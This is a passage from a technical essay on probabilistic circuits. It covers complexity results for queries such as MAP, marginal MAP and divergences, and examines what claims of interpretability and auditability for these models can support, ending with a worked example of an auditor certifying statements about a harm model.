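The same example shows that even checking whether a circuit is deterministic is coNP-complete, because β + γ is deterministic exactly when the formula has no solution. The check is tractable for structured-decomposable circuits, since one can multiply each pair of inputs to a sum unit and test whether the product is zero everywhere.

Even a mixture of two models, each with fully independent variables, can be hard to convert into a deterministic circuit. Computing the mixture's KL divergence from a set of fair coins is #P-hard, but it would be easy with such a circuit.

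Wang and Kwiatkowska cite a 2016 result by Yujia Shen and colleagues that restoring determinism after summing out variables is NP-hard, even if the original circuit was deterministic. The two problems are closely related, because summing out the variable that records whether β or γ produced the state makes β and γ overlap again.

The search remains hard even if an approximation is enough and only marginals need to be fast. Leland and Choi prove that for any ε below 1/4, it is NP-hard to turn a given distribution P into a model Q that has tractable marginals and a total variation distance from P below ε. The result covers every kind of model with tractable marginals, not only circuits.

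The proof adds one variable, Y, to a formula φ over variables X1 to Xn. The new formula is true if Y=1 and φ holds, or if Y=0 and every X is 1. Let P be uniform over the solutions of the new formula. If φ has no solution, P(Y=1) is 0 and Q(Y=1) is below 1/4. If φ has at least one solution, P(Y=1) is at least 1/2 and Q(Y=1) is above 1/4. For the two-clause formula from the first section, which has two solutions, P(Y=1) is 2/3. Comparing the marginal Q(Y=1) with 1/4 therefore decides whether φ is satisfiable.

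Leland and Choi extend the theorem to f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The KL divergence is the case f(t) = t ln t. If the second derivative of f is at least k, a divergence below kε² forces the total variation distance below ε, so finding an approximation that close is NP-hard too. For the KL divergence, a value below 0.125 nats is enough to force the distance below 1/4.

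That is a demanding standard for a large model. If a circuit over 100 independent variables loses 0.01 nats on each, the total is 1 nat, eight times the threshold. The theorem does not rule out a fast method for finding approximations with a loss that large.

It also concerns compilation more than learning. The input is a formula, and if the formula is satisfiable, at least half of the states have Y=1. A few random states from P would probably be enough to tell whether it is satisfiable, so a developer with training data from P would already have the answer.

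Leland and Choi also conclude that, unless P = NP, polynomial-size circuits cannot approximate all distributions. Their reduction doesn't establish this, because small circuits might exist that no fast method can find. For arbitrary distributions, the conclusion holds whether or not P = NP, because there are far more distributions than small circuits to approximate them.

### Whether the model still fits

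A developer can avoid conversion by choosing the structure first and learning the weights from data, but the structure may be too restrictive for the data. In the running example, the deterministic circuit represents the distribution exactly. A circuit that also has marginal determinism for X1 alone and for X2 alone must either make the variables independent or give some state probability zero. The best independent model has a KL divergence of 0.323 nats, the mutual information of the two variables. Its average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it gives to a record, averaged over the records) would therefore be 0.323 nats lower than the exact circuit's, or about 323 nats in total over 1,000 records. A model that rules out a possible state would have an infinite divergence.

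The usual test on real data is the average log-likelihood on held-out records. Every smooth and decomposable circuit computes it exactly, with one upward pass per record, so a developer can compare a deterministic, a structured-decomposable and an unrestricted circuit on the same records. The hardness theorems do not predict the result for a particular dataset.

Wang and Kwiatkowska's experiment on causal effects measures fit less directly. They drew 1,000 records from each of five known Bayesian networks and trained circuits with the marginal determinism that backdoor adjustment requires. They compared the circuits' estimates with a simple estimate from counts in the data. The table shows the average error over ten runs.

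| Network | Variables to adjust for | Error of the circuit | Error of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4 | 0.269 | 0.014 |
| Sachs | 4 | 0.180 | 0.022 |
| Child | 13 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Win95pts | 59 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| Andes | 202 | 0.038 | 0.098 |

The circuit computes the adjustment formula exactly, so its errors come from the learned distribution. With four variables to adjust for, the circuit's error is 8 to 19 times that of counting. With many variables, most combinations never occur in 1,000 records, so counting has little data to estimate from and the circuit is more accurate. The experiment does not isolate the loss of accuracy due to marginal determinism, because the circuits' structure was largely random and they were not compared with an unrestricted circuit.

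A model with a good likelihood can still give inaccurate answers about rare conditions. In the earlier example, situation B has probability 0.001 and a harm rate of 0.90. If a restructured model gives B a harm rate of 0.09 and keeps everything else the same, its average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.002 nats per record, and its total variation distance from the original is 0.0008. But a search for the most dangerous condition would rank B below situation A, whose harm rate is 0.10.

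Leland and Choi prove that a small total variation distance, which guarantees a small additive error for marginals, does not in general guarantee one for conditional probabilities. It does for the probability of the mode, so a deterministic circuit within distance 0.01 gives that probability to within 0.01. But the mode of a model with 100 variables may have probability 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small for an estimate with that error to be useful.

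### One structure for all questions

Marginal determinism is defined with respect to a chosen set of variables, so a circuit built for one marginal MAP query may not support another. Wang and Kwiatkowska give a procedure for building one circuit that supports several query sets. For each group of variables in the tree of splits, the procedure takes the intersection of the query sets that share variables with the group. The group's sum units must be marginally deterministic with respect to that intersection.

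If no shared variables remain, each sum unit can have only one non-zero input, so the group's distribution becomes a product of independent parts. Suppose an auditor wants the most probable combination of faults and, separately, the most probable combination of operating conditions. The two sets share no variables, so the procedure makes faults independent of operating conditions. The circuit then answers both queries quickly, but it can no longer represent that some conditions cause faults.

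Some commonly used restrictions are unnecessary. Wang and Kwiatkowska show that a less restrictive type of circuit supports the same sets of queries as probabilistic sentential decision diagrams.

An operation on deterministic circuits can also produce a circuit that is not deterministic. The following table lists when the result is guaranteed to be deterministic.

| Operation | Is the result deterministic? |
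|---|---|
| Fixing observed variables | Yes |
| Multiplying two compatible circuits | Yes |
| Raising to a power | Yes |
| Restructuring by the method of Zhang and colleagues | Yes |
| Summing out variables | Only with marginal determinism for the remaining variables |
| Mixing two circuits | Only if no state has positive probability under both |
| Taking the logarithm | Not in general |

The logarithm causes overlap because it turns products into sums. In the deterministic version of the running example, the probability of (0,0) is 0.46 × 0.87. Its logarithm is the sum of −0.78 and −0.14, two non-zero terms at the same state. This overlap does not affect the KL divergence, because the only step after the logarithm and the multiplication by p is a sum over states. But finding the state that contributes most to the divergence requires maximising the resulting circuit, and max-product may return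 the wrong state.

Wang and Kwiatkowska apply such rules in reverse to derive the structure that the original circuit needs for a given query. For one causal formula, the "extended napkin", they find structures that work when the treatment is fixed in advance, but none that gives the effect of every treatment in a single circuit.

This method helps a developer who knows the questions before training. An auditor often arrives after training, with questions that depend on what the model does, and has no general fast way to add the missing determinism. The developer could train a second model with the structure the auditor needs, but the answers would then describe the second model. Sampling can estimate the total variation distance between the two models, but a small distance doesn't rule out a large difference in harm rates under rare conditions, such as situation B.

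## Which audit questions are hard, and what inspectability can claim

An auditor who receives a finished circuit cannot choose its structure, so what they can establish depends on the query each question requires and on the circuit's properties. All circuits in the table are smooth and decomposable.

| Audit question | Query | Further structure that makes it tractable | Hardness without it | What sampling still gives |
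|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is an outcome, given some evidence? | conditional probability | none | not applicable | not needed |
| Which complete state is likeliest? | MAP | determinism | NP-hard | the best state drawn, with a guarantee unless the mode is very improbable |
| Which values of some variables are likeliest? | marginal MAP | marginal determinism for those variables | NP-hard, even if deterministic | the same, unless the best joint value is very improbable |
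| How much did retraining change the model, on average over its states? | KL divergence | both circuits deterministic and compatible | #P-hard | an estimate, unreliable if the new model almost rules out a possible state |
| How much did retraining change the probability of any event? | total variation distance | none of these properties is enough | #P-hard, even for independent variables | an additive error of 0.01 from about 18,400 draws |
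| How often does the model break a rule? | probability of a logical event | a deterministic circuit for the rule, compatible with the model | #P-hard | an additive error, or a relative one if violations join simple conditions with "or" |
| Does any condition make harm likely? | highest conditional probability | harm variable at the root, with deterministic and compatible circuits below it | coNP-complete to rule out | examples of bad conditions, but no proof that none exists |
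| How uncertain is the model? | entropy | determinism | #P-hard | an additive error |
| How strongly do two groups of variables depend on each other? | mutual information | structured decomposability, determinism, and marginal determinism for each group | coNP-hard, even if deterministic | an additive error |

The argument for calling circuits inspectable rests on two premises that each hold for some audit questions and fail for others. The first is that an auditor's questions are queries, and the second is that circuits answer queries exactly and fast. Peharz makes a strong claim about speed. He writes that structural constraints ensure "exact computation of a wide range of inference queries in polynomial time", and his examples include the most probable explanation, which is MAP.

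### Questions that no query answers

If a circuit gives harm a probability of 0.013 under some condition, that number is exact, but it doesn't show that harm occurs in 1.3 per cent of such cases in reality. Auditors also can't query a variable that the developer left out.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows how much evidence a check against reality can take. It certifies a world model, meaning a model of how an environment responds to an agent's actions, in an environment with finitely many states that the auditor can observe. For every pair of a state and an action, the auditor draws n fresh next states from the real environment. The true total variation distance for each pair is then at most the distance between the model's prediction and the observed frequencies, plus the margin

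$$\sqrt{\frac{D\ln 2+\ln(4m/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where D is the number of states, m is the number of pairs and α is the permitted probability of failure. The guarantee covers all pairs at once and every candidate model, even one that a developer fitted to the audit data. The term D ln 2 reflects the 2^D events that total variation covers. With 1,000 states, ten actions, α = 0.05 and a margin of 0.05, the auditor needs about 141,000 draws per pair, or 1.4 billion in total. If a state consists of 200 binary variables, D is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ and the method is out of the question.

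The 18,400 draws that suffice to compare two circuits are not enough to compare a circuit with the real environment, which supplies draws but no probabilities. An auditor can still check a single prediction against the environment with a modest sample, and circuits make it easy to compute the predictions worth checking.

### Queries that the structure does not support

The other premise fully holds only for marginals and conditional probabilities. Every other query in the table requires more structure or an approximation.

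*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes its image classifier as "inherently transparent" and "interpretable by design". A neural network recognises attributes of an image, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign, and a smooth and decomposable circuit predicts the class from them. Computing the probability of a class from known attributes takes two passes through the circuit. The system also offers two kinds of explanation for each decision, and computing either kind is hard on such circuits in general.

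One way to explain a prediction is to find the combination of attribute values that contributed most to the predicted class. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this search is generally hard but tractable for deterministic circuits, which they consider relatively restrictive. They try every combination, which is feasible because their datasets have two to five attributes.

The other explanation applies when the system chose the wrong class. It replaces the neural network's attribute probabilities with whatever probabilities make the correct class y most likely, so it maximises

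$$\sum_{a}P(y\mid a)\prod_k b_k(a_k)$$

over the probabilities $b_k$ for each attribute k. This is an average of P(y|a) over combinations of attributes, and no average exceeds its largest term. The best choice therefore puts all its weight on the combination with the highest P(y|a), which makes the explanation a search for the most extreme condition. Chen and colleagues use gradient ascent, which can stop at a local optimum, so a failed attempt to correct a decision does not prove that no correction exists.

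With five attributes, an auditor can settle both questions by enumeration. This works because there are few attributes, so it would work equally well for a neural network with the same five inputs.

### What "inspectable" can mean

Published claims use words such as "interpretable", "explainable" and "auditable" for at least four abilities: reading each unit of a model, answering a given question, proving a claim about all cases, and comparing two versions of it.

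The units of a learned circuit are harder to interpret than their simple arithmetic suggests, because the groups that a sum unit mixes need not match any named category. *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Karanam, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) aims to explain sum-product networks to domain experts such as physicians. In these networks, a product unit's factors are independent within the group of training records that reach the unit. Describing that group exactly can require a number of parameters exponential in the number of variables, so Karanam and colleagues train a decision tree to predict which records reach the unit and label the group with the tree's most important features. In a small example about whether students write, study and pass, one group is labelled "does not write".

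The result is a separate tree of independence statements. Karanam and colleagues call it "significantly easier" to read than the network, but its labels are approximations, and the paper suggests shortening the tree by deleting branches that few records support. An auditor looking for a rare dangerous situation, such as situation B with its probability of 0.001, might therefore not find it in the tree.

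In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) asks for several checkpoints inside a model's computation that people can understand without outside tools and can change with predictable effects. He excludes interpretations that are "only transparent as mathematical functions". In his example, someone can check the refund amount in a customer-service system before the system pays it. Many learned circuits would fail this standard because their sum units represent unnamed hidden choices, which makes those units transparent only in the mathematical sense.

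Hand-written circuits can meet the standard. Chen and colleagues also build circuits from rules, so that one product unit stands for "a red circle with a slash is a no-entry sign". No two of these rules apply to the same complete state, so the circuit is deterministic, and one can find both explanations above by going through the list of rules. On traffic signs, the hand-written circuit classified 99.94 per cent of images correctly, as did an ordinary neural network. On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, it reached 68.5 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for a circuit learned from data and 93.4 per cent for the neural network.

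Several recent claims of auditability outside the work on circuits also concern reading a model. *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (2026) describes auditability as "built in by the structural contract at design time". The model records what each component contributed at each step, and an auditor locates a fault by trying a repair on each suspect component and comparing how much the error falls. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) represents a learned policy as a graph of transitions between recognisable situations, with a count of the evidence for each, and suggests that linking these counts to system logs can make the model "fully auditable". *Active Inference* (2026) presents models whose beliefs and preferences drive the choice of action "in a fully explainable way". All three let an auditor trace a particular step or number to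 its source, which is valuable after an accident, but tracing one run does not show what the model would do in untried runs.

An explicit transition graph has an advantage here because it lists its states one by one. Standard methods can compute the highest probability, over all plans, of reaching a bad state in time polynomial in the size of the graph. A circuit over 200 binary variables describes 2²⁰⁰ states without listing them, far more than a graph of the same size could, but searching them may take exponential time.

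Circuits are best at answering questions that the user poses. *ExplainFuzz* (2026) uses them to generate tests that satisfy given constraints, and its subtitle calls the method "explainable". A circuit directly supports this kind of generation when the constraint fixes the values of some variables. However, the user has to know what to ask, and each answer covers one condition.

Proving a claim about all cases usually takes more computation than explaining one case. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares the two tasks on decision diagrams, linear classifiers and neural networks, and often finds a strict gap in complexity. On circuits, the exact search of Selvam and colleagues can also prove positive claims about many cases at once. One of the 1,164 discrimination patterns in their COMPAS circuit represents 512 of those patterns, because discrimination persists for unmarried people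 at a low-to-medium supervision level whatever else they disclose.

The randomised equality test and the sampled estimate of total variation can compare any two smooth and decomposable circuits, whether or not an auditor can read them. An auditor with two versions of a circuit is therefore often in a better position than one with a single version and only a general concern about it.

### Readable or compact

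Improving a model in one of these respects can make it worse in another. In *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026) propose a sum unit that sends each data point to the nearest of several learned centres. They argue that this makes the circuit easier to interpret, because each component covers an explicit region, and easier to edit, because a developer can change one region without retraining the rest. The unit is also deterministic, except at the boundaries between regions.

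But the readable rule prevents the upward pass from computing exact marginals. With centres at (0,0) and (1,1), the first region contains the points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Whether a point with x₁ = 0.7 belongs to it depends on x₂, so the circuit can no longer sum out the two variables separately, even if each component treats them as independent. Computing exact integrals over such regions is #P-hard in general. Sidheekh and Natarajan offer two remedies. The first fits one box inside each region and another around it, computes the probability of both, and passes these lower and upper bounds through the circuit. The second restricts the regions so that membership can be decided separately for each group of variables that a product unit splits, which restores exact marginals but allows fewer shapes.

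Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove a related result about world models that developers use to test AI agents before release. Many different models can produce exactly the same relationship between an agent's actions and what it observes, so a tester may choose the smallest. A tester can shrink a model by merging hidden states that behave alike. The paper shows that allowing quasi-probabilities, which add up to one but may be negative, can often shrink it further.

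Suppose earlier events determine whether each of two levers works, and the agent may pull one. The four hidden states are "neither works", "only lever 1 works", "only lever 2 works" and "both work". An ordinary model needs all four. A generalised model can drop "both work" and represent it as "only lever 1" plus "only lever 2" minus "neither", with weights of 1, 1 and −1. It then correctly predicts success with probability 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for lever 1 and 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for lever 2. But a hidden state can't be sampled with probability −1, and "minus neither" doesn't describe any situation in the world.

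Rosas and colleagues therefore call these smallest models opaque, because one cannot sample the history of their hidden states. The probabilities of the observations remain ordinary and exact, so a tester can still find out how likely an observation is, but can learn much less about how the simulated world led to it.

To study what an agent can learn, Rosas and colleagues recommend the unique smallest model whose state the agent could work out from its past actions and observations. To trace the causes of a bad outcome, they recommend models that can run backwards in time, which not all models can. Using negative weights in circuits involves a similar trade-off.

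### The comparison with neural networks

Defenders of circuits can reply that an auditor's real alternative is a neural network, which does worse. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use this kind of comparison to define interpretability. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if the question falls into a lower complexity class for the first. They do not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, but study how well it matches common opinion.

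Their example is a journal whose software rejects a paper. The paper's author might ask for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the smallest set of features that guarantees it, or the number of versions of the paper that the software would accept with certain features fixed. The table gives the results for models with yes-or-no features. A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can merge and that never tests a feature twice on the same path. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if one could solve any NP problem in a single step.

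| Question | Free binary decision diagram | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k features, or fewer, guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
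| How many ways of filling in the other features lead to acceptance? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Linear classifiers are another example of a model that is easy to read but can be hard to analyze. Anyone can read the weight of each feature, but counting the versions of an input that the classifier accepts is as hard as it is for a neural network.

One can rewrite a free binary decision diagram as a smooth, deterministic and decomposable circuit, so some circuits belong in the favourable column. Circuits without determinism can be harder to audit. Suppose a smooth and decomposable circuit accepts a case whenever the conditional probability of a good outcome exceeds a threshold, and an auditor asks whether a given set of features guarantees rejection. If the set is empty, the question is whether the circuit rejects every case. Answering it is coNP-complete on such circuits,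 as it is for neural networks in the table.

Circuits do have an advantage on other questions. A circuit gives the exact probability of an outcome when half of the features are missing, which a neural classifier can't do because it learns only the outcome given all features and has no distribution over the missing ones. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that computing Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to their average effect, is NP-hard or coNP-hard for a range of neural networks and for ensembles of decision trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that all five types of explanation it studies are harder to compute for an ensemble of trees than for a single tree. Averaging several readable models can therefore produce one that is much harder to analyze, just as MAP becomes harder when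 deterministic circuits are averaged.

### Four statements to sign

Suppose a company asks an auditor to sign four statements about a smooth and decomposable circuit over 200 binary variables. One variable records whether harm occurs, and the other 199 are inputs. The circuit has no further structure the auditor could use. One upward pass computes the overall probability of harm, which is 0.0004.

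1. "If the operator is new and the alarm is off, harm has a probability of 0.013."
2. "No harmful state has a probability above one in a million."
3. "Retraining changed the probability of every event by at most 0.03."
4. "No combination of inputs raises the probability of harm above 5 per cent."

The auditor can certify the conditional probability after two upward passes through the circuit, without giving a confidence level. The auditor only needs to note that the number describes the circuit and that rounding errors are negligible.

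Checking the bound on harmful states is a MAP question with harm as the evidence, and ruling out a state above the limit is coNP-complete on such circuits. An auditor can still check the bound by sampling. Harm has a total probability of 0.0004, so a harmful state with a probability above one in a million would account for more than 0.25 per cent of it. The auditor conditions the circuit on harm, draws 1,842 states and computes the exact probability of each. If a state above the limit existed, the chance that every draw missed it would be below 1 per cent. The auditor can therefore sign the statement with 99 per cent confidence if no drawn state exceeds the limit. A limit of 10⁻¹² would take 1.8 billion draws, and a limit of 10⁻²⁰ would take too many to be practical. On a deterministic circuit, a single max-product pass would settle the question with certainty for any limit.

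The statement also offers limited reassurance, because the 2¹⁹⁹ harmful states could have a large total probability even if each were very unlikely. Their exact total probability, 0.0004, is more useful and took one pass to compute.

To measure how much retraining changed the circuit, the auditor draws 18,400 states from the old circuit and evaluates both circuits on each. If the estimated total variation distance is at most 0.02, the auditor can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true distance is at most 0.03. But a distance of 0.03 would still allow retraining to have raised the probability of harm from 0.0004 to 0.0304, which is 76 times as high. The auditor should therefore also report the exact probability of harm under both versions.

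The auditor cannot certify that no combination of inputs is dangerous. Two passes through the circuit can confirm that a given combination is dangerous, which would refute the claim, but a failed search leaves the question open. The difficulty comes from more than the number of cases, since the claims about harmful states and retraining also cover enormous numbers of them. Sampling helps with those two claims because a harmful state that breaks the limit is, by definition, probable enough to turn up in a sample, and the largest change in any event's probability equals an average over states. But a condition that makes harm likely can be arbitrarily rare, so sampling may miss it.

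The auditor can sign weaker versions. Harm together with a condition c is at most as probable as harm alone, so the rate of harm under c is at most 0.0004/P(c). A condition with a probability of at least 0.8 per cent therefore cannot raise the rate above 5 per cent, and one pass through the circuit establishes this with certainty. Sampling gives a tighter limit on how often dangerous inputs occur. The auditor draws 3,000 complete sets of inputs from the circuit and computes the exact rate of harm for each. If none exceeds 5 per cent, then with 95 per cent confidence, inputs with a rate above 5 per cent make up less than 0.1 per cent of the cases that the circuit generates.

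Neither version protects against someone who chooses the inputs. In the earlier example, harm is certain when 20 particular fair-coin inputs all equal 1. That combination occurs about once in a million cases, so 3,000 draws have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it, but a user who knows the combination can produce it at will.

This particular circuit may still be easy, and the auditor can find out by running an exact solver. If the solver finishes without finding a bad condition, it has covered every case, so the auditor can sign the original statement without a confidence level. If it runs out of time, the best condition found so far and the solver's remaining upper bound are still worth reporting. The developer could have avoided this uncertainty by building in the structure that the table lists for this question, if such a circuit still fitted the data.
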